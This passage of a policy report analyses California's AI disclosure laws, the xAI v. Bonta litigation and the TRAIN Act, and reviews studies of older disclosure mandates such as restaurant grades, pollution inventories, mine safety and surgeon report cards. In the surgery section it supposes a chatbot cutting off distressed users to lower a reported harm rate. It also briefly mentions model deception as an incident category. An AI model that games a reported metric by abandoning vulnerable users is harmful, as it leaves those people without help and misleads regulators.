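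Bernal concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a developer trained its model on medical data. He was inclined to see the information as factual and uncontroversial, but he used the intermediate test because the Supreme Court has mostly confined *Zauderer* to misleading advertising. Under that test, he found xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown it was likely to win.

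The summaries that companies have posted weaken this reasoning. OpenAI's summary would not tell Bernal's customer whether the company had used medical data. If such general statements satisfy AB 2013, the state will find it harder to prove that the act helps consumers. If the act requires more detail, consumers may benefit, but xAI's trade-secret claim becomes stronger. California needs a level of detail that is useful to buyers without helping competitors copy a model. Disclosing the kinds of professional data used in training might meet that need, while an exact list of sources might not.

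### The vagueness claim and the appeal

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it requires. xAI complained that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", so a dataset could mean a single website or the whole public internet. It also said it did not know whether its summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. The act refers to data used for "training" in one place and for "development" in another, and "development" could cover far more material.

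Bernal noted that the act lists what a summary must contain, and that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. He left the difference between training and development to be decided when the court had more evidence. xAI's objection about length has some merit, but the attorney general could largely address it by publishing an example of an adequate summary.

xAI appealed. In its opening brief, reported in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argued that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest California had put forward, and that this was not enough to justify the act. California replied that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). In July, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief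 urged the court to apply a relaxed test to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28. Bernal has paused his part of the case, and the duty to publish remains in force.

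### What the case means for incident reports and test results

The appeal could affect many other disclosure laws. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling that strict scrutiny applies could threaten SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a firmer basis for lawsuits that might delay new rules. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably endanger fewer laws.

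A confidential incident report creates little risk of a taking, because information given only to a regulator remains secret. Sokhansanj calls SB 53's trade secret protections a "safety valve". *Monsanto* suggests, however, that a state that promised confidentiality and later published the secrets might have to compensate their owners.

The free-speech position is more complicated. Bernal treated publication to consumers differently from reporting to the government, but he defended AB 2013 on the ground that it helps buyers, and buyers never see a confidential report. California would need to rely on another interest, such as preventing deaths, which is stronger than helping people choose a chatbot. The date of an incident and a short description are plainly factual, but stating why the incident qualifies can require more judgement, especially if the company has to decide whether a model's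 deception increased catastrophic risk.

Published capability results also mix fact and judgement. A score on a named test is a fact about a product, like a car's fuel consumption. But SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and a developer could argue that this forces it to take a public position on a disputed question. California could answer that each company reports its own conclusion, reached by its own method, but that may not be enough, because the social media companies in *X Corp.* were also describing their own policies. A better answer is that the assessments concern product safety rather than a political question.

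Legislators could reduce the legal risk by requiring the factual parts of the STREAM standard, such as scores and margins of error, rather than conclusions about danger.

### The TRAIN Act's subpoenas

An illustrator cannot learn from an AB 2013 summary whether Grok trained on a particular drawing. The TRAIN Act, which senators introduced in July 2025, would let copyright holders request a subpoena from a court clerk if they swore to a good-faith belief that a developer had used their work. The subpoena would require the developer to hand over copies of the works it used or records that identify them. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. That presumption could give developers a stronger incentive to disclose than AB 2013's uncertain penalties.

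The records would go to one person with a specific reason to ask, so a trade-secret claim against disclosure should be harder to win than one against publication. But the copyright holder would first need grounds for suspicion, and the public would learn nothing directly. Developers would probably resist. OpenAI urged California legislators in December 2025 not to require companies to tell copyright holders whether their works had been used, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). The TRAIN Act is still a proposal and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

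## Older disclosure mandates whose effects were measured

Nobody has yet measured whether an AI disclosure law changed how developers behave. California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and it covers all the leading American developers at once, so researchers can't compare them with a similar group that the law doesn't cover. Economists have had decades to study older disclosure mandates on restaurant hygiene, pollution, mining, heart surgery and workplace safety.

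Most studies of these mandates compare organisations that had to disclose with similar ones that did not, before and after the duty began. This method, called difference in differences, counts any extra change in the first group as the effect of disclosure. The estimate is wrong if something else affected only one group at the same time, and most disputes about these studies are about whether that happened.

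### Information at the moment of decision

In their book *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that disclosure works when it becomes part of decisions that people and companies already make. That requires several things to happen in turn:

1. People receive information they care about, in a form they understand, when they are making a choice.
2. They are able to choose differently, and some of them do.
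3. The company notices the change and connects it with the disclosure.
4. It responds by improving its product or conduct, rather than by making its figures look better.

The households Meadows described, with a meter in the hall, met all these conditions, but an AI disclosure can fail to meet any one of them. For example, a customer may not have time to read a long system card, or may have built so much software around one model that switching would cost too much.

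### Letter grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles restaurant grades are the book's model of good disclosure. In November 1997, a television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county passed a rule requiring restaurants to post their latest inspection result in the window. Restaurants got an A for 90 points or more, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s, and those with lower scores had to post the score itself. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, and the rule let diners see what they found.

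Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), matched restaurants' hygiene inspection results with their sales-tax records. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once restaurants had to post the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

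Inspection scores rose by about 5% where restaurants had to post their grades and 4% where they could choose. Jin and Leslie did not treat the small difference as strong evidence for the unravelling argument, even though a county grade is easy to verify, because many owners who had a choice may have been preparing for a mandate.

According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003. Higher scores could also mean that inspectors had become more generous, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness and found that these had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California.

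Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited that illness result in 61% of the debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Ho and colleagues had hoped to use hospital admissions in their own trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, but found the numbers too erratic. They returned to the California data and extended it from five years to 26.

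"New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading" (2019) found that a large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by eggs from a single ranch, had struck Southern California before Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants. The outbreak was fading just as restaurants began posting their grades. Salmonella cases fell at least as fast in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

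| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran the original calculation as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades, and found almost the same apparent effect there. When they used those counties as the comparison group and added a term missing from the original equation, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

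In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant effect. The outbreak is a simpler explanation, so the 20% figure should not be used as evidence that disclosure works.

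Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so those still stand. They also did not prove that grades have no effect on health. In an earlier version, they wrote that better study designs could not detect even a substantial effect. Hospitalizations for food-related illness are rare and clustered. A single outbreak in 2014 put about 186 Californians in hospital, nearly a fifth of a typical year's total. Serious AI incidents may be just as rare and clustered, so a change in their number would be weak evidence of whether a new law was working.

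SB 53's transparency report is the AI disclosure most like a restaurant hygiene grade, because it comes out when customers are deciding whether to use a new model. But a county inspector grades every restaurant on the same scale, while a developer writes its own report about tests it chose. A letter grade is also quicker to read. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants when San Francisco's hygiene scores appeared on the review site Yelp. A prominent warning about the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%.

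A single grade would be harder to design for AI models than for restaurants, because nearly every diner wants a clean kitchen but buyers of AI models have different priorities. Leslie told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that a common grade would also work less well for health insurers, because some customers want low prices and others want the best care.

### Pollution figures and share prices

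People other than customers may act on a disclosure. The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, requires manufacturing plants to report their releases of listed chemicals above a set amount. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant. The law did not limit the releases, but the reported total fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989, after allowing for market-wide movements. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures.

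*Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most after disclosing their emissions later cut those emissions by more than others in their industries. This fits Fung, Graham and Weil's sequence well, with investors as the readers. But companies whose figures shocked investors may also have had more cheap ways to reduce pollution, and might have made larger cuts even if their share prices had not moved.

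Plants also faced other environmental rules during these years, so the whole fall cannot be attributed to the inventory. Bui questioned the common belief that disclosure had caused the fall, and used differences between states to study how petroleum refineries behaved (*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, 2005).

Some of the reported fall may not have occurred, since plants can estimate their releases instead of measuring them. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always come with a similar fall in the readings. Monitors also pick up chemicals from other sources, so a mismatch does not prove that a particular plant gave false figures.

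A second test was based on the first digits of the reported numbers. In many sets of figures that vary widely in size, a number starts with the digit d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. People who guess or invent figures often produce a different pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two closely regulated chemicals, failed this test. The problem may not have lasted, since Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) later found evidence that reports of lead emissions had become more accurate.

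The EU's public summary of training data is the nearest AI equivalent to the inventory, because companies describe their own conduct on a standard form and publish it under their own names. Publishers' server logs could provide an independent check, as air monitors do for the inventory, at least for crawlers that identify themselves. The inventory gives pounds of each chemical, so a reader can rank companies and see whether they improve from one year to the next, but the size ranges on the EU form are too wide for that.

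### Mine-safety records that were already public

Publishing information is sometimes not enough. The US mine-safety regulator has posted injuries and inspection results on its website since 2000, usually adding inspection results within a day. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners registered with the securities regulator to repeat their safety records in their financial reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the owner must also file a notice within four business days.

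Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines belonging to the 151 companies under this duty with other US mines. Relative to the other mines, citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries fell by 13%. But coal mines also produced less per hour of work, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

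Investors could have found all of this information before, but few people visited the regulator's website, which ranked about 54,500th in the United States by traffic. The site also listed violations by individual mine, so investors had to work out which company owned each one. The financial reports combined the records of each owner's mines and made it harder for managers to claim they had not known about the violations.

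A company's shares fell by an average of 0.41% after it filed an imminent-danger notice. Mutual funds sold shares, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. Both reactions were stronger than when a citation appeared only on the website.

The main doubt is whether the Upper Big Branch disaster, rather than the reporting rule, made large listed companies more careful. Christensen and colleagues examined a 2006 law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to all mines, and found that the two groups of mines responded to it alike. The groups had also followed similar trends before 2010. These findings are reassuring, but Upper Big Branch killed about twice as many miners as the accidents behind the 2006 law and could have had effects that those accidents did not.

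Anthropic's securities filing of November 10, 2026 is the closest AI case. In it, the company told investors, who might never read its risk report, that it judged it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. But Anthropic wrote that threshold and assessed itself against it, whereas a government inspector decides whether a mine has broken a rule. Some developers also have no traded shares, so the share-price effect would not apply to them.

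The mining result suggests that AI rules could, at little expense, require developers to list their incidents once a year in a single signed document, even if the list disclosed nothing new. Those incidents are now scattered across blog posts, system cards, news reports and public databases.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that databases don't record.

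Earlier studies of New York's reports found that deaths after bypass surgery fell sharply. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues suspected that this was partly because surgeons were choosing healthier patients. In a survey, 63% of heart surgeons had said that the reports led them to accept only healthier candidates.

Dranove and colleagues studied about 1.8 million elderly Americans admitted to hospital with heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, so that their data would include the people surgeons turned away. They compared the two states with the rest of the country, using patients' hospital stays in the previous year to measure how ill they were.

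- Bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere. Heart-attack patients as a whole did not.
- Surgeons performed more bypass operations, but only on healthier patients.
- Sicker patients were less likely to receive angioplasty, an alternative that opens blocked arteries without bypass surgery.
- The rate at which sicker patients returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%.
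- Hospital spending on the average heart-attack patient rose by about 4%, though this result was weaker when the comparison used only nearby states.

Because of the reports, more of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals, which are often better at treating difficult cases, but the harm outweighed this benefit. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, as earlier studies had done, deaths within a year appeared to fall by about one percentage point.

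A hospital's published death rate for surgery can improve while more of its patients die. Suppose a hospital has 100 heart patients, and 20 of them are sicker in ways the state's database does not record. After surgery, 2% of the healthier patients and 10% of the sicker ones die. Without surgery, 20% of the sicker ones die. If the hospital stops operating on the sicker patients, its published rate falls from 3.6% to 2%, but expected deaths among the 100 patients rise from 3.6 to 5.6.

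| | Surgeons operate on everyone | Surgeons refuse the 20 sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths after surgery | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Published death rate | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Deaths without surgery | 0 | 4 |
| Deaths among all 100 patients | 3.6 | 5.6 |

Dranove and colleagues studied only the first few years, in two states. They noted that hospitals might invest in better care over a longer period, and that a different design could reduce the harm. For example, a state could publish death rates for everyone admitted with a heart attack, so a hospital couldn't improve its figure by refusing to operate.

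AI developers could face the same temptation if they had to report rates of psychological harm among chatbot users, as Gomez and colleagues propose. A company could lower its rate by making its chatbot end conversations with people who seemed distressed. Some of those people might then use a product with weaker safeguards, or get no help at all. As in the heart-surgery case, a regulator would need to follow everyone at risk, including people whose conversations were cut off.

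The comparison is imperfect because New York and Pennsylvania had detailed clinical data and a clear outcome, death. An AI company would use its own software to flag conversations that showed signs of harm, so it could change the figure by adjusting the software.

### Press releases and the workplaces nearby

Each year, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects fewer than 1% of the roughly eight million workplaces covered by its rules and those of its state counterparts. In 2009, it began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications but did not tell employers about the cutoff.

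The cutoff created something close to an experiment, because a factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first is named in a press release. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this difference to find that other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries after a press release about one employer. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance.

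In a 2017 draft, Johnson found that violations fell by 73% at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of the one named in a press release. He estimated, conservatively, that one press release was worth at least 40 inspections. The exact figure depends a good deal on the method, but even at 40, a press release is very cheap for what it achieves.

It is less certain why compliance improved. Managers may have feared trouble with their own workers, or a story about a nearby employer may have reminded them that OSHA inspects workplaces and issues fines. In the draft, compliance improved only in areas with strong unions, which favours the first explanation. The American Economic Association points out that the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken the effect.

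California's public lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is more like these press releases than like a report filed by a developer, because the state chose to publicise one company's alleged failures. Other developers will have noticed, but there are only a few frontier developers and they already follow each other's troubles closely, so they probably learned less from the publicity than a small factory learned from a local news story. OSHA also had inspectors to find the violations, and SB 53 doesn't provide any.

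Staff could still put pressure on AI companies. Few AI researchers belong to unions, but many could easily find a job with a competitor. Publicity about a safety failure may therefore worry managers even if customers ignore it.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that most disclosure mandates do not work. In 2011 they called these mandates a "spectacular failure", a phrase Ho and colleagues quote, and they expanded the argument in their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014).

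They argue that a mandate succeeds only if legislators identify the right information, companies supply it clearly, and the people who receive it read it, understand it and use it well. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. In practice, many people never start reading, because they have little time, the subject is unfamiliar, and every new notice competes with all the others.

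They think simplifying a notice does not solve the problem, because many decisions are complicated and a short notice has to leave out important information. They also think legislators choose disclosure because it costs the government little and few people object to it. A disclosure law can then take the place of a rule that would have done more. California's experience lends this some support, since the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later.

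The best reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that they mainly study notices to ordinary consumers, such as loan documents and privacy policies. Many AI disclosures go to people whose job is to read them, including regulators, journalists, investors and rival developers. These readers have more time and knowledge than a borrower signing a mortgage, and one of them can act for thousands of people who never see the report.

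Investors responded to the Toxics Release Inventory within a day, but even large declines in reported releases raised nearby house prices by no more than 0.5%. Home buyers had good reason to care about pollution, yet they seem to have made little use of the figures.

Consumer notices can also change a company's conduct even when customers have almost no power. A 1996 law required water suppliers to send customers a yearly report on contamination and rule violations. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts. Violations fell by 30% to 44% at the larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer. Few households can change their water supplier, so managers were probably responding to actual or expected embarrassment and complaints.

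Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism therefore applies most strongly to California's AB 2013, whose training-data summaries are meant to help consumers choose between products. It applies least to the model reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office, whose officials can ask questions and order changes. But officials still have to read the reports, and the AI Office has few people to do it. Even expert readers can miss available information, as professional investors apparently did with mine-safety violations, which they could have looked up for ten years before Congress put them in financial reports.
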